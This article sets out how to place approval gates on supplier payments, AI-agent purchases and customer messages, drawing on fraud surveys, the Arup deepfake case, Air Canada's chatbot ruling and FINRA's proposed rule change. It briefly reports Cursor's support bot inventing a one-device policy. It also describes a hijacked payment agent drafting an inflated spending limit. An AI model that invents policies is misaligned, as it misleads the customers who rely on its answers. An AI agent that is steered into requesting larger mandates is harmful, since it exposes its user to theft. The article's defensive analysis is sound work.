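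The thief usually begins by breaking into a supplier's mailbox or registering an email address that looks almost the same as the supplier's. The thief learns from the supplier's correspondence which invoices are due, who handles them and how the two companies write to each other. Shortly before a large invoice is due, the thief emails the customer's accounts department to say that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk then enters the new account in the supplier's payee record.

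The real invoice then comes up for payment. It matches the purchase order and the delivery note, and the approver sees a familiar name and the expected amount. The bank sends the money to the thief, who moves it elsewhere. The company may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, perhaps weeks after the transfer became final.

When the only false information in a payment is a changed payee record, the approver who releases the payment has almost no sign that anything is wrong. The approval gate therefore belongs at the step where a clerk changes the record.

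Business email compromise is fraud through a hijacked or imitated email account. It affected 74% of organisations in the AFP survey, and the criminals mostly posed as suppliers or executives who wanted payment instructions changed. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from it at $3 billion, most of it sent by wire, according to CyberScoop. AFP estimates that 20% of payment fraud attempts succeed, although companies can count only the attempts they notice. Among organisations that experienced fraud, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of what they lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

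One AFP respondent described a thief who took over a key supplier's mailbox. The company's staff put the thief's fake invoices through every normal approval step, and someone entered the new bank details before the treasury department could confirm them. The extra approvers didn't catch the fraud because they were all reading the thief's documents.

In the survey, 94% of companies say they confirm changes by calling an authorised contact at a number from official records, and 63% of those rate the practice very effective. The same share of companies require senior managers to sign off large transactions, but only 52% of those rate that very effective. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of how many forged requests each check catches. It is still plausible that phone calls work better, because a senior manager who reads a forged request sees the same forgery as the clerk.

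Calling to confirm new bank details doesn't help if the phone number comes from the same email as the details. Staff at another company in the survey did this, and the thief confirmed the account. The company avoided a loss only by luck. Its software failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the real client. When the thief complained, staff sent a wire, which came back because the thief's account couldn't accept wires. Staff spoke to the client only after that.

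### Arup's video call

In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, they were all AI-generated deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

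The employee was suspicious at first and asked sensible questions, so a reminder to be careful would have helped little. The thieves supplied the message, the meeting and the faces, and each seemed to confirm the others. An approver looking at a payment screen can be in the same position, because the supplier's name, the invoice and the account number may all have come from one person.

Calling a known number works because the company chooses whom it contacts. The employee could have left the meeting and called the finance chief through Arup's own directory. The thieves could have defeated that check only by controlling the real executive's phone or changing the directory. For the same reason, an incoming call doesn't confirm the caller's identity, however familiar the voice sounds.

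The phone number used to confirm new bank details has to come from records older than the request. A thief with access to a supplier's email could send a new phone number one month and new bank details the next, so a company should confirm changes to contact details too. The caller should also ask the supplier to read out the account number, because a busy person might just say yes if asked, "Did you change your bank account?"

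Deepfakes remain a small part of payment fraud. In the AFP survey, 7% of organisations that experienced payment fraud reported a deepfake attempt, while 70% named fraudulent email as a source.

### Checking the name on an account

Banks traditionally sent money to an account number without checking that the account belonged to the person named on the payment. An instant transfer leaves no time to correct a mistake, so the EU's 2024 law on instant payments requires a check before the payer approves the transfer. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which replies within seconds whether they match, nearly match or don't match. If they nearly match, the payer sees the account holder's actual name. The payer can go ahead despite a warning, but may then be unable to claim a refund from the bank.

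Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to run this check on both ordinary and instant euro transfers. The Portuguese central bank's service covered 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The planned EU Payment Services Regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers and require banks that get it wrong to refund the money.

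When a supplier's account changes, the bank's name check takes little effort and catches careless thieves. If the clerk enters the supplier's name with someone else's account, the bank reports a mismatch before the money leaves. But a thief can ask the company to pay a "finance partner" and give the true name on that account. The bank will then report a match, because it checks only who holds the account, not whom the company owes. Staff should therefore compare the account holder's name with the contract and treat any change of name as a new payee.

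Companies can also lose the protection by accident. The law lets business customers opt out when they submit many payments together, because a few near matches could hold up a whole payroll. A company that opts out should check each account when it enters or changes the payee record. This is a better time to check anyway, because nobody is rushing to meet the bank's cut-off.

### The EU's fraud-rate thresholds

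EU law also normally requires banks to make customers who pay online prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code from their phone. The code must be specific to the amount and the payee. Technical standards from 2018 let a payment provider skip this check for payments that look low-risk if its measured fraud rate is low enough.

| Largest payment without the check | Maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate, remote bank transfers |
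|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments of that type divided by the total value of remote payments of that type, measured over 90 days. A provider that handles €1 billion of remote card payments in that time can use the €250 limit if fraud is no more than €600,000, and the €500 limit if fraud is no more than €100,000. A provider that exceeds its maximum rate for two quarters in a row must stop skipping the check until its record improves. Providers must also assess each payment for warning signs, such as malware or an unusual location.

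This risk threshold rises and falls with results, unlike most companies' approval limits. The rules also give the provider a reason to be careful about skipping the check. If it skips the check and a thief gets through, the customer generally doesn't bear the loss, although businesses can agree to give up that protection.

Most companies would struggle to copy the percentages because they make far too few payments to measure such low fraud rates. They could still follow the same principle by lowering their limits after a loss and raising them only after a long clean record.

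These checks protect against stolen cards and passwords but not against bank-detail fraud, because the employee who pays the thief is a genuine user and passes every identity check.

According to Zammit and Savona, the Payment Services Regulation keeps the two-part check and clarifies its exemptions, including the one for low-risk payments. The percentages could still change. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect new technical standards, including criteria for exemptions, 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that EU governments adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament has listed its final vote for 14 December. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, which will be late 2028 at the earliest, and the wider name check follows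 six months later.

The regulation also makes banks refund consumers deceived by a thief posing as their bank, but this rule doesn't cover supplier fraud against a company. Its change to spending limits is a more useful model for approval gates. Customers will be able to set their own limits, and an increase made by app or phone will take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. A thief who persuades someone to raise the limit therefore can't empty the account immediately. Customers can switch off the delay, but that change is also delayed.

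### Permission in advance for AI agents

If an agent buys things while its user is asleep, the user can't approve each payment. Payment companies have responded with signed mandates, in which a person sets limits beforehand and software checks each purchase against them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, launched with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

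The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to pay. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs a mandate for exactly that purchase, which is an ordinary approval gate. A user who will be absent signs an "open" mandate that states limits. *Agents of Commerce* gives an example from an earlier version, in which a user wants a particular pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale, and the agent asks for a maximum price, a size and a colour.

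The open mandate also contains a key that identifies the agent. When the agent finds the shoes, it uses that key to sign a "closed" mandate for the specific basket and payment. The seller checks that the basket fits the user's limits. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against those limits before releasing the details. Ordinary code, not a language model, must carry out both checks. The signatures reveal any later change to the limits. AP2 also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

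In a dispute, the signed records show what the user allowed and what the agent bought, but not whether the purchase was sensible. For example, an agent could buy worthless shoes of the right size, colour and price from a dishonest seller.

The agent also drafts the mandate that the user signs, so a hijacked agent could ask for a limit of $2,000 on a $120 pair of shoes. AP2 requires a trusted screen, without a language model, for the signing step, so the agent can't disguise the limit. But the user still has to read it, and approvers often don't. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt failed. Since the specification treats the agent as a possible attacker, payment companies should keep their own record of which mandates an agent has used.

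The card networks have similar schemes. Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, and the cardholder can set limits on that token. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists Visa's Agentic Ready programme, which began in March 2026 with Britain and Europe in its first phase. It also lists a scheme that American Express launched in April, the first from a card network to include purchase protection for agents.

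AP2 covers purchases from online sellers, but a company can write the same kind of permission for supplier invoices. For example, it might let an agent pay one packaging supplier up to $5,000 per invoice and $10,000 in any seven days until 31 March, and only to the account on file. The account restriction is the most important limit, because without it the agent could obey the others and still pay a thief.

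### Consent and liability

The law has not yet been adapted to such permissions. In March 2026, Britain's FCA said it would consider whether agent payments need new or different rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July, HM Treasury acknowledged that the main UK payment regulations predate AI agents and asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need to change. Britain's competition authority, however, confirmed in March that existing consumer law applies when an agent makes a purchase. In the EU, the ordinary authentication rules still apply to agent payments, as Osborne Clarke explains.

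The hard cases are payments that stay within the agent's written limits but that nobody wanted. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that pays a real invoice twice after misreading an update, and one that pays an invoice matching its purchase order while the company is disputing the goods. Both payments could pass every authentication check. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the central question is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it.

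If the company is liable for every payment that was technically within the limits, it will hesitate to use agents. If the provider is liable for every unwelcome outcome, agents may become too expensive to offer. Ashfords expects liability to depend on how clear the permissions were and how each party behaved. It advises providers to define maximum amounts, approved payees, frequency, duration and the circumstances that need fresh confirmation, and to keep a record of what the agent relied on.

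Until courts or legislators decide who is liable, a company should assume it will bear the loss from any payment its agent makes within the limits the company set. It should keep those limits to an amount it can afford to lose, and have any promise of reimbursement from the agent's provider written into the contract.

### Gates on payees, amounts and totals

A company needs one payment gate on the payee record, where an approver checks that the account belongs to the supplier, and another just before release, where an approver checks that the company owes that amount now. Most payments should not have to go through either gate.

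| Action | Approval gate | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a payee or changing bank or contact details | Someone other than the person who entered the details, after a call to an independent number | Name check by the bank |
| Releasing a payment above the amount limit | An approver who did not prepare it | Comparison with the purchase order and delivery |
| Releasing a payment that takes a running total over its limit | The same approver, who also sees the earlier payments | Limits for each payee and for all payments together |
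| Recurring payment to a known payee, within limits | None | Duplicate check and regular review of the accounts |
| Raising a limit | A senior approver | A delay before the new limit applies |

Suppose a company makes 250 payments a month, 15 of them over a limit, and changes five payee records. If only those 15 payments and five changes need approval, its approvers make 20 decisions instead of 250 and have time to check by phone. The Euro Banking Association's *Agentic AI in Embedded Finance* (2026) similarly recommends human checkpoints for critical decisions and explicit limits on what an agent may decide. An agent can prepare a change to a payee record, but it shouldn't be able to approve the change or edit the phone number that the approver will call.

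The payee gate also makes the remaining payments safer. If the account on file belongs to the real supplier, money paid on a fake invoice in that supplier's name goes to the supplier instead of the outsider who sent it. Mistaken payments also go to the real supplier, which makes them easier to recover. In the earlier cost example, a gate on payments to a known supplier broke even at $40,000. If suppliers return 80% of mistaken payments, only a fifth of the money is at risk and the break-even payment rises to $200,000. A small company may still want a much lower limit, because one loss of that size could ruin it.

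A new supplier is harder to verify than an existing one because the company has no earlier phone number to call. If the supplier is fake, the number on its invoice will reach the thief. The approver should check with the employee who ordered the goods and look up the supplier in an official register or another source that the supplier didn't provide. If possible, staff should send the first payment by batch transfer, which gives them a few hours to cancel it.

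Someone can avoid a limit on individual payments by splitting a large payment, but a limit on the running total can stop this. Suppose approval is needed for any payment above $40,000 and any payment that brings a payee's seven-day total above $60,000. If someone splits $90,000 into three payments of $30,000 within seven days, the first two go through and the third waits for approval. The total must cover any seven days in a row. If it restarts every Monday, a thief can take $60,000 on Sunday and another $60,000 the next morning.

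A patient insider could still send $60,000 a week, or $240,000 between four-weekly reviews. A monthly limit would reduce that, as would a limit based on each supplier's usual bills. A supplier who normally receives $8,000 a month doesn't need a $60,000 limit. A thief with several accounts can stay below the limit on each one, as someone could have done with the five accounts in the Arup case, so the company also needs a limit on total unapproved payments.

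Urgent requests put pressure on the people who operate the gate. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes someone who received an urgent payment request that appeared to come from their boss, who was sitting beside them. Most recipients can't check so easily. Since criminals often pose as executives, no executive should be able to waive the phone call, and an unanswered approval request should never release the money.

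Paying late is usually cheap by comparison. At 10% annual interest, a one-day delay on a $250,000 invoice costs about $68. In the earlier example of changed bank details, a phone call to the supplier prevented an expected loss of $2,250. For payments that can't wait, such as wages or the release of goods from a port, the company should have a backup approver on call.

If nobody can reach a supplier to confirm its new account, staff can pay the old one, which the company has already verified. If the change was genuine and the old account is closed, the bank normally returns the money, and the supplier waits a few more days.

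## Customer messages: must a person read each one first?

A company can't take back a message once a customer has read it, but it can usually send a correction. One wrong reply normally harms one customer, often only slightly. Companies also send far more replies than payments or code releases, and a customer in a live chat won't wait an hour for an approver. Thieves have less to gain from messages than from transfers, though some customers will try to talk an agent into a discount. Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, because a customer who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

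Some messages carry much more risk than an ordinary reply.

| Kind of message | Spread of one mistake | What a correction can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Usually one customer | Most mistakes, if it arrives before the customer acts |
| Mass mailing | Everyone on the list, within minutes | Wrong facts, but not leaked data |
| Regulated promotion, such as an advertisement for a fund | Everyone who sees it | The wording, but not purchases that people have already made |
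| Commitment to a refund, price or contract | Usually one customer | Little, if the law holds the company to its promise |

These kinds of message overlap. A reply that promises a refund is also a commitment, and most regulated promotions go to many people. A company should therefore decide which messages need approval based on what they do, not on whether they are sent by email or chat.

### The cost of reading every reply

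The agent in the earlier sampling example sends 1,000 replies a day, 1% of them wrong. At two minutes each, reading them all takes about 33 hours, a full day's work for four people. If the reviewers catch half of the errors, they stop five wrong replies a day, at nearly seven hours of reading per error caught. Half may be optimistic, since physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. If a wrong reply costs $100, stopping five saves $500 a day, which is less than the reading costs.

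Approving a mass mailing takes much less time per customer than approving messages one by one. An hour spent reviewing a mailing to 100,000 people is less than a twentieth of a second per recipient.

The $100 figure holds only if mistakes are isolated, but an agent that misreads the returns policy may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks. Over a month, that could have the same effect as a mass mailing that nobody approved. Reviewers checking a 5% sample might not notice the error until the agent has misled dozens of customers, so it is better to prevent recurring mistakes by controlling which information the agent can use.

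### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay it.

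The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

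Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers rejected this because customers have no reason to know which part of a website to trust.

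A company should plan on having to honour what its agent tells customers, even though one with a clearer contract might do better than Air Canada did. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by failing to submit the contract terms it relied on.

Approving the policy page would not have prevented the mistake, because the page was correct. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked. If the chatbot chose from prewritten answers, an approver could have compared this one with the policy page once and protected every customer who asked. If it composed each answer itself, an approver or an automatic check would have had to compare each reply with the page it linked to just before the chatbot sent it. The automatic check would have been far cheaper, and the contradiction was probably plain enough for it to catch.

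A gate on refunds would not have helped either, because the chatbot only described a policy. The airline was liable for that description even though the chatbot paid nothing and named no amount.

In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update doesn't help customers who have already received the wrong answer, but the company can find them and write to them if it records which source each reply used.

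### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI agent, saying that a subscription covered only one device. The company had no such policy. The user posted the answer online, and other users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, explained that a support bot had made the mistake, and said that the company would label AI-written support emails.

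Nobody could have caught this by approving help pages, since the policy wasn't on any of them. A person who read the reply before it went out could have stopped it, but only if they knew the company's policies well enough to notice that this one didn't exist.

It takes less staff time to let the agent state a policy only if it can point to an approved page. A second model can then check whether the page supports the reply. If no page answers the question, the agent passes it to a person. This handoff would also have alerted Cursor's staff to the logouts, which were a product fault. Labels help customers judge how far to trust an answer, but they don't correct wrong answers.

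Cursor's case also shows that a bot's reply to one customer can do wider harm, because that customer can show it to thousands of people.

### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter and added that this was not a drill. There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

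The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US communications networks, investigated and found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recording that included the words "this is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real, selected the live alert and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation. Other officers on duty understood that it was a drill.

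The confirmation prompt failed because it went to the person who had made the mistake. A second officer would probably have stopped the alert, since the others had understood the recording correctly. The agency later required two people to send an alert. The rule is sensible for a message that reaches a whole state, but it depends on a second person always being on duty, since people would have only minutes to find shelter in a real attack.

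The two-person rule does not address the 38 minutes it took to correct the false alert. The agency had no plan for correcting one and had not written a correction in advance. A company that sends mass mailings should have a draft correction ready and let any staff member on duty send it, for the same reason that engineers should be able to restore old code without waiting for approval.

Unlike an emergency agency, a company can send a mailing in stages. If it first sends a sales offer to 1,000 of its 100,000 customers and waits an hour, a wrong price will reach only 1% of the list during that hour. Replies from those customers may reveal a mistake that the approver missed.

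### FINRA's approval rule for US brokers

Rule 2210 already requires US brokers to get approval for many messages, according to a FINRA (2026) notice that proposes to change the rule. It defines a retail communication as a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A registered principal, who is a suitably qualified supervisor, must approve the communication before the firm uses it.

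A message to 25 or fewer retail customers counts as correspondence, which firms can supervise more flexibly. Firms have similar flexibility with messages that go only to institutional investors, posts in interactive online forums, and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. Every message must still be fair and balanced and must not mislead.

The limit of 25 is a risk threshold based on the number of recipients. It is easy to apply, but it accounts for only part of the harm. A broker could send the same letter to 25 new customers every 30 days, or about 300 a year, without a principal's approval, and one of those letters might persuade a retired customer to move their life savings.

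AI makes the count harder to use. An agent could write 5,000 individually worded letters that all promote the same fund, which would have much the same effect as sending one letter to 5,000 people. According to FINRA, a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature.

### The July 2026 proposal

On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms decide which retail communications a principal must approve before use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the supervision of brokers' communications.

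FINRA gives several reasons. AI can produce so many messages so quickly that approving each one is difficult. Firms also struggle to tell which rule applies to an AI-written message, because that depends on how many people receive it and whether it promotes something. On social media, it has become harder to distinguish fixed posts, which need approval, from interactive ones, which don't. Some firms and other commenters had also complained that requiring a principal's approval fits badly with using AI to review messages.

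Firms would have to consider eight factors when writing their procedures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Factor | Example that would favour approval before use |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | A complicated fund that the firm has never sold |
| Qualifications and experience of the people who prepared or endorsed the message | A paid influencer with no financial training |
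| Whether it recommends an investment or promotes a product or service | A post urging people to buy a share |
| Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or third party | A sister company's insurance policy |
| Whether it appears tailored to an audience or individual | A letter to recently widowed customers |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | A chart that starts at a market low |
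| Medium and distribution method | A short video that viewers can share |
| History of problems with particular products, services or methods | A broker whose last three posts needed correcting |

The list has no weights, so two firms could reach opposite answers about the same message. It also leaves out how quickly the firm would notice and correct a mistake, and it covers the number of recipients only as far as the distribution method does. Firms could add both, since the list is not exhaustive.

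A firm that stopped approving every retail communication in advance would have to train its staff, record the training, monitor messages and keep evidence that its procedures worked. Research reports for retail investors would still need approval before use. The standards for message content would stay the same, except for a simpler provision on recommendations, and the firm would remain fully responsible for what it sent.

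### What got past the principals

Firms must file some of their retail communications with FINRA, whose staff check them against the rules. They must file some of these at least ten business days before use and others within ten business days afterwards. A principal must approve each communication before the firm files it, so any violations the staff find are in messages that a principal has already approved.

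| Required filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All filings before use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filings before use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Filings before use with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filings after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

Principals had therefore approved roughly 18,000 communications that broke the rules. FINRA's figures don't separate technical violations from misleading claims. Nobody counted the bad drafts that principals sent back, so the catch rate can't be calculated.

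The 13% (176 of 1,315 filings) concerns a narrower part of the proposal. Firms that advertise a fund using their own performance rankings or comparisons must now file the advertisement before use and wait for FINRA staff to clear it, which took an average of 17 business days in 2025. FINRA wants to let these firms publish first and file within ten business days. It argues that 13% is relatively low compared with 24% for all filings made before use.

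That comparison is misleading because new firms push up the 24%. Excluding filings from firms' first year, about 6% of filings made before use broke the rules, so 13% is roughly twice the rate for established firms. The 13% is also higher than the rate of about 10% for the other fund communications that firms file after use.

A better argument for the change is that few faulty advertisements would reach investors before anyone at the regulator saw them, about 59 a year at the past rate. If a firm filed on the last permitted day and the review took the average 15 business days, an advertisement could run for five weeks before the firm heard of a problem. FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on false information in the meantime. The harm would depend on how many of the 176 violations were serious.

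FINRA proposes to tighten its filing rule for new firms. For their first year of membership, firms must file widely distributed communications with FINRA before using them. But about 60% of those that filed waited more than 91 business days to make their first filing, which used up part of the year. Under the proposal, the year would start with the first filing. This change is well justified because 69% of first-year filings broke the rules, and it suggests a similar trial period for a new AI agent.

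### The economic assessment and the comments

In its economic assessment, FINRA expects firms to save principals' time on low-risk messages but to spend more on written procedures, training and monitoring. It gives no dollar figures for either. It expects no material loss of protection for investors, but it doesn't estimate how many faulty messages principals stop today, a figure readers would need to judge that claim.

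The savings would go mostly to firms that send many communications. The average firm filed 299 communications in three years, but half of the firms filed eight or fewer. These counts include only the communications that firms had to file, so the totals sent are higher. Still, a firm that sends a few promotions a year gains little from a new risk policy, and the proposal would let it keep approving every communication.

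Several people who work with the rule support the change, including Mannello and Collins. Mannello, who has reviewed communications under the current rule, prefers review based on risk (*Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*). Collins asks whether a firm has to read every message to decide how risky it is. If so, the firm saves nothing, but it can avoid this by sorting messages by facts that software can check without a human reader, such as the product, the sender and whether the text came from an approved template. Collins also asks whether a documented sample would satisfy the regulator, which the proposal leaves unclear.

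Arroyave, who has worked in compliance technology at a broker, objects that firms would have to write "reasonably designed" procedures without knowing what an examiner will consider reasonable. Arroyave also asks that firms using AI to review messages record which model version checked each one and regularly measure how often the AI misses violations or wrongly rejects messages. These are good requests, because a firm that replaces principals with software needs to know how many violations the software catches. Arroyave also wants ambiguous or slang-filled messages to go to a person by default, arguing that AI can't judge them reliably, but provides no test results. A firm could test this by giving the same messages to its model and its principals.

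Another point in the comment is that a company can't review messages it never captured, which matters for any company that relies on review afterwards. If staff also write to customers on WhatsApp but the archive holds only email, even a large sample will miss the WhatsApp conversations.

ICFDT (2026), which issues credentials for people who work with derivatives, supports the proposal but argues that firms can't apply the factor on qualifications, because a supervisor has no good way to verify what a paid influencer says about their own training. It recommends giving more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. For AI-written messages, it recommends judging the person who checked the output. ICFDT admits that it would benefit from a rule that favoured credentials, but its objection is sound.

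State regulators had been more cautious before this proposal appeared. Their association, NASAA (2025), wrote a letter on the wider review of FINRA's rules, asking for changes that were "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first.

Comments closed on 11 September 2026. The proposal can take effect only if FINRA adopts it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves it. Until then, principals must keep approving retail communications. Almazora (2026) reported in October, in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, that the SEC has approved a separate change to Rule 2210 on what brokers may say about future performance, which will let them share targeted returns with investors.

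FINRA has also cut back its own checks on letters that brokers send when they want to move many customers' accounts and treat silence as agreement, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA trims pre-review of negative-consent bulk transfer letters*. A customer who overlooks such a letter has in effect agreed to the transfer, so the broker should have its own approver read the letter before sending it, even if FINRA no longer does.

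### Gates on sources, mailings and commitments

At most companies, a person should approve the agent's policies and templates before it starts answering customers, and should also approve any message before it goes to many people or commits the company to a large cost.

| Message or source | Approval gate | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Help page, policy or template | The policy's owner, before the agent can use it | A date for checking it again |
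| Single reply based on an approved source | None | Automatic comparison with the source, and review of a sample afterwards |
| Question that no approved source answers | A person writes or approves the reply | A new help page if the question keeps coming up |
| Mass mailing | One approver, before each send | Staged sending and a prepared correction |
| Regulated promotion | Whoever the rule requires | A record of the approved version |
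| Refund, price or contract term above a limit | Someone responsible for the cost | A limit on the daily total |

Suppose a company's agent sends 5,000 replies a week. In the same week, staff change five help pages, send two mailings and receive 50 requests for refunds above the limit. Approvers make 57 decisions, plus any on questions that the help pages don't cover. If staff also read 5% of the replies afterwards, they read 250.

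The person who approves a mailing should see the finished message, the number of recipients and how the company chose them. A draft with a blank for the customer's name doesn't show whether the software has matched names to the wrong addresses. Software can check the match for every recipient, while the approver reads a few finished copies and decides whether the company wants to make the offer.

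A limit on what an agent can commit the company to needs two checks, one for payments and one for promises. A gate on the refund tool catches payments. Promises are harder to catch because they appear only in the text of a reply, so an automatic check has to look for replies that offer money, quote a price or agree to a contract term. The check can compare a quoted price with the catalogue and hold the reply if the two differ. It should treat a general statement, such as "you can claim within 90 days", as a policy, because it has no amount to compare with a limit.

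A new agent should start with a person approving each reply. If the approvers find no errors in the first 300, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, assuming they catch every error. If they catch only half, the true rate could be almost 2%. The company can then switch to checking a sample of replies, one subject at a time. Questions about delivery dates may be ready for sampling months before questions about cancelled contracts. The company should go back to approving each reply when it changes the model or adds a subject.

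### Vulnerable customers and regulated advice

Sampling works badly for customers who can't absorb a mistake. Suppose 2% of 1,000 daily replies go to people who are recently bereaved, seriously ill or in debt. A random 5% sample will include one of those 20 replies on average, and on more than a third of days it will include none. Reading all 20 as well takes little longer, but if staff read them the next day, they may be too late to help, because customers can act on a reply the same day, as Moffatt did when he booked a flight on the day of the death.

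The agent should pass a conversation to a trained person as soon as the customer mentions something like a death or unpaid debts. Holding the reply for approval instead could make matters worse for someone who needs an answer at once. If no one is available, the agent can send approved text that gives an emergency number and says when a person will respond. Some customers won't mention their circumstances, and an automatic check will miss some who do. Clear, correct policy pages matter most for these customers, because nobody will know to give them extra help.

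Regulated advice is the clearest exception to checking only a sample of replies to single customers. Under Rule 2210, a letter that recommends an investment to one customer is correspondence and doesn't need a principal's approval beforehand, although the SEC's separate rules on recommendations still apply. But the low number of recipients doesn't indicate how much that customer could lose. If 1% of an agent's recommendations are wrong and each wrong one costs $50,000, an approver who catches only a third of them prevents an average loss of about $167 per recommendation, far more than the $20 each approval costs in the earlier examples.

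A company could let its agent explain what a pension is and leave individual recommendations to a qualified adviser. If the agent drafts the recommendation, the adviser should look at the customer's finances before reading the draft. Otherwise the adviser may approve the draft because it sounds reasonable, even if it is wrong for that customer.
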